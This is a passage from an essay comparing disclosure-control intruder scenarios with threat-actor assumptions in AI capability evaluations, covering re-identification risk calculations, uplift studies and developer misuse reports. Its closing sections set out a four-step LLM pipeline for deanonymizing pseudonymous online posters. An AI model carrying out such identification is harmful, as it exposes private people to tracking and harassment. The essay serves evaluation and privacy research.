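# Specifying realistic adversaries for dangerous capability evaluations: lessons from statistical disclosure control

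## Intruders in statistics and threat actors in AI evaluation

Census offices and survey agencies have for decades used statistical disclosure control, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing confidential facts about identifiable people. Dangerous capability evaluation is a much younger practice, in which AI developers and government institutes test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. Both practices inform decisions about release, and judging whether a file or a model is safe to release requires first deciding who might misuse it and what skill, motive, time and resources that person has.

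Statisticians use the term "intruder" for a hypothetical person or body that tries to learn confidential information from released data. AI evaluators usually use "threat actor" for the person or group they assume will misuse the model. In both fields, a finding of "safe to release" holds only for the adversary the testers assumed. A file that is safe from a curious neighbour may not be safe from a company with a database of every adult in the country, and a model that is little use to a first-year student may be very useful to a trained chemist. No published work appears to compare the two fields in full, so any lessons for AI evaluators from statisticians' experience must be inferred.

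### Tables, microdata and disclosure

Agencies publish data mainly as frequency tables, which give counts of people in each category, and microdata, which are files with one record per person or household, released without names or addresses. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) offers microdata from the 2021 census of England and Wales at three levels of access. Anyone can download a teaching sample of 1% of person records, with 19 variables and no geography finer than the region. Analysts who register and accept a licence can use 5% samples with up to 89 variables. Only accredited researchers can use the 10% sample of persons, which has 189 variables and geographic detail down to the local authority.

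Releasing data can lead to two kinds of disclosure. Skinner, in *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data*, defines identity disclosure as linking a known person to a record or another part of the output. Attribute disclosure happens when an intruder can work out a fact about an identified person, such as their income or health.

Identity disclosure can look harmless by itself. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual from European statistical institutes, gives a table of 70 people by sex and marital status that includes only one unmarried woman. Anyone who knows her can find her in the table but learns nothing new. But if the agency also publishes the table broken down by hours worked, the same reader learns that she works 15 hours a week or less. Sometimes an intruder can learn about a person without identifying them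 in the table. In another of the handbook's tables, all six married people work full time, so a reader who knows only that a neighbour is married learns that the neighbour works full time.

The usual worry with microdata is matching. The intruder has a list of named people, from a public register or from memory, and looks for characteristics that appear both in the list and in the released file. These shared characteristics are called key variables. Auxiliary information is everything the intruder knows or can obtain apart from the release. Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes.

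Here is an invented case. An agency releases a 10% sample of a region's population, and three of its rows are these:

| Sex | Age | Occupation | District | Children | Long-term illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60–64 | Vet | North | 5 | Yes |
| F | 30–34 | Teacher | North | 2 | No |
| M | 60–64 | Teacher | South | 0 | No |

An intruder knows that Anna Berg is 62 and works as a vet in the North district. Only one row in the file fits, and it records a long-term illness, so the intruder concludes that Anna has one. The match may be wrong, because other people who fit may be missing from the file. If four people in the district, including Anna, share her sex, age band and occupation, the chance that the row describes her is one in four. Skinner gives the general rule that when *F* people in the population share a combination of key values, an exact match is correct with probability 1/*F*.

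The risk depends on what the intruder knows, even if the file stays the same. Someone who also knows that Anna took part in the survey can be certain that the record is hers, because only one sampled record fits her. Someone who knows that she has five children can also be certain, provided none of the other three women has five. An intruder with an old register that still lists Anna in the South district finds no match. The same row can therefore carry a risk of a quarter, one or zero.

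The agency can count the sampled records with a given key but usually does not know *F*, so it has to estimate the average of 1/*F* for records that are unique in the sample. It must first decide which variables the intruder knows, and it does this with a disclosure scenario, a stated model of what an intruder wants, knows, has and does. Pannekoek and Willenborg, in their preface to Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical disclosure control* (1999), break the standard scenario into events: someone makes an attempt, has a database that shares key variables with the file, and finds a unique match, and the match is correct. Elliot and Dale, in the same volume, add the intruder's motives and means.

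*Microdata*, a chapter of the European handbook, calls the scenario "the hypothesis underneath the risk estimation" and lists the assumptions behind its own. The intruder has a register that covers the whole population, tries to match every record, and faces no recording errors in either source. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, but the chapter also assumes that the intruder has no information beyond the register, so the scenario is not the worst case for an intruder who knows more. The chapter also accepts different scenarios for different releases. A nosy neighbour is a suitable threat for a public file, while accidental recognition is the concern when a trusted researcher has the data.

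### Capability evaluations and their adversaries

AI developers don't specify the adversary in writing as routinely as practitioners of statistical disclosure control do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that common testing methods all rely on assumptions about the threat actor, and that evaluators often leave these assumptions implicit.

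Question sets are the cheapest evaluations to run. One well-known set has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work. Nobody plays the attacker in such a test, but a high score matters only if someone can ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and act on a correct one. Evaluators often compare scores with those of human experts. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains that treating expert performance as the threshold for danger assumes that novices who remain well below it would not pose an unacceptable risk. Questioning a model cannot test this assumption, because it is about people.

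In agent tasks, the model acts on its own, using software tools over many steps, for example to break into a practice computer system. Evaluators must decide how much elicitation to do, that is, how much prompting, tooling and further training to use to draw out the model's full ability. They also choose the number of attempts. Zhang asks whether success within five tries or within a hundred better reflects the time and money an attacker can sustain. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, with five attempts, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, with a hundred. Evaluators who report only one of these figures are implicitly assuming how persistent the attacker is.

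Human uplift studies measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with a stated baseline of what the person could achieve without it. Typically, one group works with the model and a control group has only ordinary internet search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio *U* = *HAI*/*H*, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If 10% of novices finish a task unaided and 40% finish it with the model, *U* is 4. If the participants are specialists who go from 80% to 88%, *U* is 1.1. The ratio therefore depends on the participants as well as the model. Where unaided people never succeed, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag because the model has enabled someone to do what they could not do before.

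A participant in such a study stands in for a threat actor, whether or not the researchers describe one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) does describe its threat actors. More than 500 non-experts wrote attack plans in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Participants in the first three groups needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. They planned as a lone extremist with $7,500, while the nuclear group planned as a smuggler with $75,000. By the study's criteria, the pre-release model gave material uplift only in the radiological domain, and a repeat test after changes to the model found none there either. Because the study specifies the adversary, readers can see how far the result applies. It is evidence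 about poorly funded people with a little training, and does not show what a graduate chemist or a funded team could do with the same model.

Developers' own policies vary more in how fully they describe threat actors. Zhang collected the descriptions in the published safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026. Magic, a coding start-up, described a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's policy specifies "a non-subject matter expert" for CBRN threats. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no threat actor. Labels such as "well-resourced" appear repeatedly without figures. Microsoft's policy sensibly requires elicitation to reflect the resources available to the relevant actors, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks it down for giving too little detail about those resources.

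These policies mostly lack an adversary specification, a written statement of the assumed threat actor's goal, skill, resources, model access, time and attempts. One specification will seldom be enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence on biological misuse, recommends separate uplift figures for different groups of users and levels of expertise. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but still lack practical skill. States may gain less in relative terms because their baseline is already high, although a small gain could matter more in their hands.

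### How the parts correspond

| Part | Disclosure control | AI capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Intruder | Threat actor |
| Written assumption | Disclosure scenario | Adversary specification |
| Thing released | Table or microdata file | Model, as downloadable weights or a hosted service |
| What the adversary adds | Auxiliary information, such as a named register | Knowledge, skill, money, materials, tools, other models |
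| Success | A correct match or inference | A completed task |
| Comparison point | What the intruder could learn without the release | What the threat actor could do without the model |

The analogy is weakest in the fourth row. An intruder mostly needs information and some skill at matching, and the breach is complete once the match is made. A threat actor who wants a weapon must still acquire materials and do physical work after getting good information from a model. An AI evaluator therefore has to specify more than a statistician does, and can make more mistakes in doing so.

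### Where the comparison breaks down

An agency holds the true records, so it can match its own file against a stand-in for the intruder's database and calculate the attack's precision, which is the share of attempted identifications that are correct. The US Census Bureau has checked an attack on its 2010 tables against the confidential census records. But an agency can score an attack accurately and still have assumed the wrong attacker. Skinner warns that a realistic stand-in for the intruder's data is hard to construct, and that the agency must know exactly which people appear in both sources.

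Evaluators cannot carry out a catastrophic attack as a test, so they use harmless proxy tasks. In Gupta and colleagues' study, experts estimated how likely each plan was to succeed, but no one executed the plans, and the researchers regard this gap between estimated and actual success as irreducible. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a well-run study also removes obstacles a real attacker would meet, such as getting into a laboratory or obtaining materials, which would tend to make misuse look easier than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a proxy only after it has predicted performance on similar tasks, for example with an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25, meaning that it accounts for over a quarter of the variation in results. This improves on guesswork, but it leaves unchecked whether the proxy also predicts performance on tasks that researchers may not run. Cyber capabilities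 are easier to test directly, because a model can attack an isolated test system and evaluators can see whether it gets in.

Forms of release also differ in how much control they leave the publisher. A statistical agency cannot recall a published file, and a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work. With a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch how people use it, tighten the filters or cut off access. Public microdata therefore resemble open weights, while the ONS secure sample is closer to a hosted model with vetted users. However, an agency's protections are harder to undo than those on an open-weight model. When an agency replaces exact ages with five-year bands, the exact ages are gone from the file, and an intruder has to find them elsewhere. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous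 requests leaves the underlying ability in place, and, as Zhang notes, people who hold the weights can train the refusals away.

The harms also differ in scale. An intruder usually hurts the people identified, one record at a time. An intruder can also do wider damage, but only indirectly. Hundepool and colleagues warn that people who doubt an agency's protection may stop answering its surveys. Gupta and colleagues' chemical, biological and radiological tests used scenarios in which a single attack was meant to cause 100 or more casualties.

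Skinner describes disclosure control as seeking the most useful output whose risk stays below a maximum, and observes that agencies struggle to name any maximum except zero, which they could generally reach only by publishing nothing. In practice they tolerate some risk, and an average over many records is a reasonable guide to it, because most wrong matches do limited damage and make the correct ones harder to trust. An average over the participants in an uplift study is a poorer guide, because if a model gave 99 users no help but enabled the hundredth to build a working weapon, the average uplift would be low but the result would be unacceptable.

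## Deciding who might attack and why

Before the 1991 census, British census offices had published no samples of individual records, although other countries had released such samples to researchers. Marsh, Skinner and colleagues (1991), in *The Case for Samples of Anonymized Records from the 1991 Census*, argued that Britain should do the same. To persuade the census offices, they had to show that the risk to confidentiality was small, and they wrote that risk as a product:

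pr(identification) = pr(identification given attempt) × pr(attempt)

Here pr(attempt) is the chance that anyone tries to identify a person in the file, and pr(identification given attempt) is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Marsh and colleagues admitted that pr(attempt) was hard to assess, so they assumed that someone would try. They then calculated the chance of success for one particular intruder, the holder of a large database, such as a credit reference agency, that wants to add census information to its records on named people.

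Dale and Elliot, in *Proposals for 2001 SARs*, a later reassessment of these samples of anonymised records (SARs), set out the four probabilities in the calculation:

- The person is in the sample: 0.02, because the file covered 2% of the population.
- The person is unique in the population on eight key variables: 0.02, an estimate from census data for Tuscany.
- Both files record those variables identically: 0.6.
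- The intruder can verify that nobody else in the population fits: 0.001. Marsh and colleagues thought the true value was zero but needed a number to multiply by.

The product is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in four million. Marsh and colleagues also saw this figure as a reason to think pr(attempt) was low, since few people would bother with an attack that was almost certain to fail. The census offices accepted the argument and released a 2% sample of individuals and a 1% sample of households.

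The figure is low mainly because of the verification step. Without it, the figure rises a thousandfold, to about one in 4,200. The sample of individuals held some 1.12 million records. On the same assumptions, about 13,400 of them (1.12 million × 0.02 × 0.6) belonged to people who were unique in the population and whose details would match an outside file exactly. A credit agency could not tell these matches from the false ones and would spoil its own database by using them all, but that deters only an attacker who cares whether the matches are right.

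Dale and Elliot's matching experiment suggests how often a match would be wrong. They compared the census sample with a government household survey from the same year, using 18 variables that they had spent months making compatible. Among survey respondents from April 1991, 219 matched exactly one census record. ONS staff checked these matches and found that six were correct, a precision of 2.7%. Dale and Elliot conceded that an intruder might not need to verify a match to damage the census, but they kept the factor of 0.001 for verification when they redid the calculation with newer data, and got 1.73 × 10⁻⁷.

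### Motive determines method

Elliot and Dale had already made the general objection, in Statistics Netherlands' 1999 volume, that the chance of success depends on the method of attack, which depends on what the intruder wants. Marsh and colleagues had named journalists and computer hackers as possible intruders, but calculated the risk only for a database holder. Their figure therefore describes the general risk only if database holders are the main threat and matching a whole database is the best way to attack. Elliot and Dale doubted both. They added political organisations, government departments, law enforcement agencies and identity thieves to the possible intruders, but said they weren't accusing any of them of planning an attack.

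If we treat the kinds of attack as alternatives, their objection turns the single product into a sum:

pr(identification) = Σ pr(attempt of type *k*) × pr(identification given attempt of type *k*)

The total may be large even if the value for one type of attacker is small. What deters one type also doesn't necessarily deter another, because a method that is useless to a credit agency may suit someone else well.

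Elliot and Dale proposed describing each possible attack under 11 headings. The table below applies them to a company and to a journalist. Some entries are theirs and others are inferences from their account.

| Component | Company enriching its database | Journalist discrediting the census |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Fuller records on known people | A published match that makes people distrust the census |
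| Means | A large database, statistical skill, computing power | Facts about one or a few distinctive people |
| Opportunity | A licensed copy of the file | A licensed, borrowed or stolen copy |
| Attack type | Match the whole database | Match anyone who can be found |
| Key variables | Fields that the database shares with the file | Whatever is known about the chosen person |
| Target variables | Must add to or confirm what the company holds | Hardly matter |
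| Effect of data divergence | Errors and old data spoil many matches | Errors matter little if nobody checks |
| Likelihood of success | Needs many correct matches | Needs one believable match |
| Goals achievable by other means? | Buy the data or run a survey | Infiltrate the census-taking itself |
| Consequences of attempt | Breach of licence, a corrupted database | Lost public trust, even if the match is wrong |
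| Likelihood of attempt | Low, for lack of commercial gain | Hard to judge |

Under the heading of motivation, Elliot and Dale include both a broad rationale, such as discrediting the census, and a goal, which is the state of affairs the intruder is trying to bring about. They insist that disclosure is only a means to that goal, so likelihood of success means the likelihood of reaching the goal. A journalist, for example, can get a good story without a fully verified match. Under opportunity, they thought it prudent to assume that anyone determined to attack a widely distributed file could get a copy, so they set the probability of access close to one.

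They also distinguished five types of attack. In a database cross match, the intruder compares a whole outside database with the file. In a search for a specific individual, the intruder starts from one known person; their hypothetical example is a tax authority that checks the income of someone it suspects of evasion. In a search for an arbitrary individual, any person will do, because the intruder only wants to claim that identification is possible. In an attack on a specific group, the intruder chooses people who are distinctive or well documented, such as members of a profession that publishes a register. In reversed matching, which can be combined with any of these, the intruder starts from an unusual record in the file and looks for the person it describes.

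These types differ greatly in what they require of the intruder. An intruder searching for a named person in a 2% sample will usually fail, because 98% of people are not in it. Starting from a striking record in the file avoids this problem.

*Building disclosure scenarios*, guidance from the UK Anonymisation Network, still uses the scheme. It rearranges the headings into inputs and outputs and includes the question of how changes to the data or its surroundings would alter the attack. It also covers a case with no motive, in which an analyst browsing a file happens to recognise a neighbour. Its example is a widower aged 16, one of only seven in the UK in the 2011 census. Such accidents are unlikely in a large file. If the analyst decides to act on the discovery, the case becomes a deliberate attack.

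### When a wrong match is good enough

The difference between the company and the journalist can be put mathematically. Duncan and Lambert, in *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*, modelled the intruder as someone deciding whether to claim that a record belongs to a target. Let *a* be the intruder's cost of making no claim when the target's record is in the file, and *b* the cost of making a wrong claim. If *q* is the probability that the target's record was released and *p* is the probability that the best candidate is correct, the intruder gains by making a claim when

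*b*(1 − *p*) < *a q*

Suppose an agency holds records on 1,000 people and releases 20 of them without names. An outsider who cannot tell the people apart has *q* = 20/1,000 and *p* = 1/1,000. Claiming a link is worthwhile only if *a*, the loss from missing a link, is more than about 50 times *b*, the loss from making a wrong one. A wrong link harms a company that wants accurate records at least as much as a missed one, so the company makes no claim. A malicious outsider who wants to embarrass the agency may lose a great deal by staying silent and almost nothing by being wrong. Duncan and Lambert observe that this person will claim a link however likely it is to be false.

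They argue that if the agency can't easily deny a false claim, it should aim to make any claim look unwise, and that preventing correct matches is not enough. Reducing the detail in the file may not achieve this, since the malicious outsider doesn't rely on that detail. Preparing a public rebuttal might do more. Elliot and Dale likewise thought that the effect of a failed attack on public confidence would depend partly on how the statistical office handled the publicity.

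A single match can have serious consequences for the organization that released the data. After reporters identified one person from search queries that AOL had published, the company's chief technology officer left and the person responsible for the release was dismissed.

### Paass's scenarios and the cost of an attack

Gerhard Paass, a researcher at a German national computing centre, systematically varied the intruder in the 1980s. His 1988 study used six scenarios with between seven and 68 key variables, depending on what each hypothetical intruder might already know. In *Nutzung von anonymisierten Einzelangaben aus Daten der amtlichen Statistik* (1987), a volume from Germany's federal statistical office, he works through a targeted search. The intruder knows that Markus Müller earns about 45,000 marks and spends about 27,500. A record in the file shows an income of 45,053 and spending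 of 29,300, along with debts of 90,000 marks and liver damage. How likely the record is to be Müller's depends on how large the usual errors are and how many other households look similar.

*Identification risk for microdata stemming from official statistics* (Blien, Wirth and Müller, 1991) reports that in Paass's experiments, an intruder whose file shared about 40 variables with the release could identify nearly half of the people present in both. The data were not safe even when only 15 variables were shared. However, Paass had made the intruder's file by adding artificial errors to the official file.

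Blien and colleagues tried the same method with a real outside source, a handbook of German academics. They assumed the intruder was a social scientist on a "fishing operation", trying to identify as many people as possible in a census-type survey, no matter who they were. In one run the method produced 11 identifications at a certainty level of 99%, of which two were correct. The computing alone cost about 140,000 marks, and the team took around a year to get the program working on their data.

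They concluded that a rational intruder would hire a detective, or run a new survey if they wanted data on many people. This mattered legally as well as practically, because German law let researchers have data if identifying someone would take more labour, time and money than the result was worth. The conclusion is convincing for an academic who wants facts about colleagues, but less so for someone who wants to show that official data are unsafe, because a detective's report would be useless for that. The prices are also from 1990, and a judgement about the cheapest way to reach a goal needs revising whenever one of the options gets cheaper.

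### The intruders on record

Agencies mostly imagined attacks by companies, officials and journalists, but researchers carried out most of the published ones. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 successful attacks, six of them on health data. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 to demonstrate or measure a risk. Two others produced evidence for court cases, and journalists carried out the remaining one. None was by a company enriching its database, the intruder in Marsh and colleagues' calculation.

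On average the attacks identified 26% of records, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 48%. That average is a poor guide to the risk for a well-protected file, because only two of the attacks were on data that met existing standards for removing identifying details. One of these used health data, and the researchers correctly identified two of 15,000 records. The other matched the British census sample with the household survey. El Emam and colleagues all did consulting work on de-identification, so they had some stake in the subject. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, added that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics.

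The list is not good evidence that malicious intruders are rare, even though Dale and Elliot reported no known attempt on the 1991 samples or on census samples in other countries. The review could include only attacks that succeeded and that somebody made public. Researchers have every reason to publish their attacks, but a bank or an insurer that identified its customers in a medical file would want to keep that secret. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry, and note that nobody is likely to publish the details of such an attack.

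How much we can infer from a lack of known attacks therefore depends on the attacker's motive. A journalist who wants to discredit a census has to go public, so years without a scandal are fairly good evidence that few journalists have succeeded, but very weak evidence about people who wanted the information for themselves. Suppose a file has been available for ten years with no known attack, and that attacks occur independently at a constant rate. If every attack became known, this record would be hard to reconcile with a rate above 0.3 attacks a year (at that rate, the chance of seeing none is about 5%). If only one attack in ten became known, the same record would be compatible with up to three a year.

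Any such estimate also holds only under the protections in force at the time. British users of the samples had to sign a legally binding promise not to identify anyone, and the files left out fine geographical detail. If these measures are why nobody attacked, the lack of attacks is a poor reason to relax them.

Later work has not settled the matter. Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary, in *Re-Identification Attacks*, describe a "worryingly rising number" of successful attacks, but the number would also rise if more researchers were looking for weaknesses. A 2025 article, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, still relies on El Emam and colleagues' count of six attacks on health data.

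### Actors and goals in AI threat models

AI developers' guidance partly overlaps with Elliot and Dale's headings. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, the range of actors from novices to state-level groups, and the intentions they have considered. Each scenario should specify an actor, a weakness, a technique and an estimated impact. The report also distinguishes deliberate misuse from unintended hazards.

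Elliot and Dale begin with what somebody wants, whereas the Forum says threat modelling typically begins with the worst outcomes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and works back to the people who could cause them. This suits a policy about catastrophes, but it can mean that motive gets little attention. The thresholds the report quotes from developers mostly describe what a model can do. Amazon's describes the attacker's skill but not their goal. Meta's includes widespread economic damage through fraud and scams, which at least implies an attacker who wants money.

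An attacker's goal determines what an AI evaluator should count as success. A thief needs working access to an account. An extortionist may need only a threat that the victim believes, just as the journalist needs only a match that readers believe. Somebody who wants to embarrass a developer can do it with one alarming answer, even if the instructions in it would fail. An evaluation that scores technical correctness would count both the extortion and the embarrassment as failures, although both attackers got what they wanted. For an attacker who wants to build a weapon, the opposite error would be to count an answer that merely looks dangerous as a success.

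Developers' reports give some evidence of who misuses their models and why. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, and another who was selling ransomware made with its model and apparently could not have written working malware unaided. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the coding agent against about thirty targets and had broken into a few of them. The criminals wanted money, and the group was spying. The Frontier Model Forum says that most developers' cyber thresholds concentrate on unskilled attackers. Of these three cases, only the ransomware seller closely resembles such an attacker.

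Three cases are too few to show how common each kind of misuser is, and the way they came to light matters as much as it did for El Emam and colleagues. Published attacks on data over-represent researchers because researchers publish their attacks. A developer's reports cover people it caught misusing its hosted service, so they will miss many people who run downloaded models on their own computers, and probably the more careful misusers of hosted ones. Developers should use such reports to revise their lists of actors, as the Forum advises, but they shouldn't drop an actor just because it hasn't appeared in a report.

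### Other routes to the goal

Elliot and Dale argued that the likelihood of an attempt depends crucially on whether intruders could reach their goal by other means. Dale and Elliot applied this reasoning to the census, arguing that someone who wanted to discredit it would find it simpler to infiltrate the census-taking than to spend months matching records.

Anyone specifying an AI adversary needs to ask the same question, which is whether the person would choose the task at all. This is broader than the question about baseline, which takes the task as given. A criminal who wants money might buy stolen passwords instead of looking for a new software flaw. If so, a model that is good at finding flaws may change that criminal's behaviour very little, even if a test shows large uplift on the task. A spy who needs access to one well-defended network has fewer alternatives, so the same uplift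 could matter more.

Evaluators shouldn't dismiss a risk just because attackers have easier alternatives. Attackers often have a reason for preferring one route, and a better model may turn a route that used to be too slow or expensive into the easiest one. An evaluator who writes "easier alternatives exist" should therefore name the alternative, the actor and the date.

### Keeping the probability of attempt separate

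Marsh and colleagues' formula is still useful for AI because it separates the probability that an attempt succeeds from the probability that someone makes one. Testers can study the first with an experiment that estimates how often people of a certain kind succeed at a proxy task with a model's help. They mostly can't study the second, because an experiment doesn't show how many such people will try to cause harm. The editors of the Statistics Netherlands volume thought it generally impossible to quantify the probability of an attempt, and Elliot and Dale offered only a pragmatic judgement of it.

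Combining the chance that an attempt succeeds with the frequency of attempts too early can obscure a model's effect. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%. With two attempts a decade, the expected number of successes per decade rises from 0.02 to 0.10. With one attempt every fifty years, it rises from 0.002 to 0.01. The model's measured effect is the same in both cases, and the tenfold difference between the forecasts comes entirely from a guess about how often people will try. A reader who saw only the final number could not tell whether a low risk reflected a weak model or an assumption that attempts are rare.

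A model may also change the number of attempts. If easier success encouraged six attempts a decade instead of two, the expected number of successes would be 0.30, fifteen times the original figure rather than five times. Marsh and colleagues similarly argued that poor odds would deter intruders. Their argument is weaker for AI because matching two files took months of skilled work, while asking a chatbot for help takes minutes, so even poor odds may not put people off. Duncan and Lambert's intruder also acts on the perceived chance of success, so someone who overrates a model may attempt an attack that fails, while someone who underrates it may never try an attack that would have worked.

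Frontier AI frameworks already mix the two judgements in places. The Forum reports that they generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced cyber groups, and suggests that such groups may gain less from the tools and may pay more attention to international norms. A test with skilled participants could partly show how much capability these groups gain, but judging whether norms restrain them, and so lower pr(attempt), requires intelligence about the groups themselves. A developer that leaves such a group out should state in its specification which of these reasons it relied on, because new evidence could overturn one but not the other.

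Separating the likelihood of an attempt from its likelihood of success also helps in choosing safeguards. Statistical offices use contracts and restricted access to make attempts less likely, and coarser data to make them less likely to succeed. Identity checks and the threat of prosecution may discourage people from misusing a hosted model without making the model less capable. A developer that relies on those measures to judge a hosted model safe has to reassess its safety before releasing the weights.

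## Setting the adversary's skill, time and money

Somebody with enough skill, time and money could identify people in almost any useful file of individual records. An agency that publishes such files therefore has to decide how much effort to guard against. Lawmakers and regulators in Germany and the UK made part of that decision for agencies there.

### Legal limits on effort

Germany's Federal Statistics Act of 1987 allows statistical offices to give individual records to universities and other independent research institutions, provided that attributing a record to a person would take a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour. German statisticians call this "factual anonymity", as opposed to absolute anonymity, which would rule out identification altogether. The standard allows for any skill or method, but specialist staff and computing count towards the cost, as did the 140,000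 marks' worth of computing in Blien and colleagues' experiment.

It is harder to decide what the intruder's effort and expense should be disproportionate to. They are usually compared with the value of the information to the intruder, but that value depends on the intruder's goal. German law narrows the problem by allowing only researchers, who have a duty of secrecy, to use these files.

Under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, an organisation must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify people, taking account of cost, time and technology. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, part of its March 2025 guidance, that organisations can ignore a "purely hypothetical or theoretical" chance of identification, but not hackers or dishonest employees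 who might get hold of the data. The ICO adds that the more feasible and cost-effective a method becomes, the more an organisation should treat it as reasonably likely to be used.

Neither law specifies whom a tester should imitate, so the ICO described a "motivated intruder" in its 2012 code of practice on anonymisation. This person knows nothing about the target at the start but is determined and reasonably competent. They use the internet, libraries and public documents, question people who might know more, and may advertise for information. Under the 2012 code, the intruder has no specialist equipment or specialist knowledge, such as hacking skills, and does not commit crimes such as burglary. An organisation could use this description to test a release by asking capable people to attack it, as the UK census office did for the 2011 census.

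There are several plausible reasons for leaving out specialists. If every release had to withstand the best statisticians with the best databases, organisations could publish very little. A town council can ask an employee to spend an afternoon searching the web, but it can't easily hire an expert in matching records. Blurring the published file also does little to stop someone willing to burgle an office or hack its computers, because they can go straight for the original records, names included. The last reason, and the only one that depends on the price of skill, is that specialists were scarce and expensive, which made an attack that needed one less likely.

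The 2025 guidance keeps the basic description but weakens the exclusions. The ICO now warns that an intruder "may well use specialist knowledge or equipment or resort to criminal acts" if the data seem valuable enough. For financial data and confidential files, it tells organisations to consider intruders with stronger capabilities, tools and resources. The ICO also lists AI chatbots among the obvious sources an intruder might use, alongside church records and the electoral roll. The guidance has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.

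The ICO does not count an educated guess as a disclosure, even if it is right, because the intruder lacks a degree of certainty. But the ICO's list of motives includes undermining public support for releasing data, and Duncan and Lambert's malicious outsider could do that with a false claim. A release could therefore pass the test and still be open to attack by someone with a motive the ICO lists.

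### When skill became cheap

Assuming an adversary without specialist skill made sense while ordinary people could not get that skill cheaply. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that they now can for one kind of identification, which is using large language models (LLMs) to work out who wrote pseudonymous posts online.

Their first experiments used an agent, an LLM that searches the web and chooses what to look up next. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent to identify the user. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer 86 times. Its recall, the share of findable people it identified correctly, was 67%, and its precision was 90%.

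The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision, and nine of 36 people discussing their careers at 90% precision. The researchers also tried it on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine and got two wrong. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand and couldn't be sure of them.

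Each profile cost between $1 and $4. Dividing by recall gives about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification on Hacker News, and $4 to $16 in the careers group. In 1991, Blien and colleagues concluded that a rational intruder would hire a detective instead of matching files. The agent does something like a detective's work in minutes, at a price that the information gained would almost always justify.

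Because the agent relied on web search, the researchers couldn't tell how much of its success came from the LLM and how much from the search engine. They therefore built a second attack with four fixed steps:

1. **Extract.** An LLM reads a person's posts and lists revealing details, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software converts each list into numbers, so that similar profiles lie close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates.
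3. **Reason.** An LLM compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks the best match. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and keeps only those above a chosen level.

Lermen and colleagues compared this pipeline with a method adapted from a well-known 2008 attack on Netflix film ratings. The older method counts the characteristics that two profiles share and gives rare ones more weight. They ran both on three datasets in which they knew the right answers:

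- **Across sites.** They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the pipeline's recall was 45.1% and the older method's was 0.1%.
- **Across communities.** They divided the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between the site's main film forum and five smaller ones, then tried to match the two halves. At 99% precision, recall was 2.8% for the pipeline and zero for the older method.
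- **Across time.** They divided Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart and matched 5,000 earlier profiles against 10,000 later ones. At 99% precision the pipeline still found about a third of users.

At 90% precision, recall was as high as 68%, compared with almost zero for the best method without an LLM. Recall was also higher for people who had written more. In the film test, at the same precision, it was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

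Most of the improvement at high precision came from the reasoning step. In the LinkedIn test, search alone found 4.4% of people at 99% precision, and adding the reasoning step raised this to 45.1%. Marsh and colleagues assumed that a credit agency could hardly ever verify a match. An LLM can now do some of that checking where the text is detailed enough.

These tests mostly assumed that every target had a match to find, which a real attacker can't count on. If π is the share of targets who do have one, then

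precision = π·*TPR* / (π·*TPR* + π·*FMR* + (1 − π)·*FPIR*)

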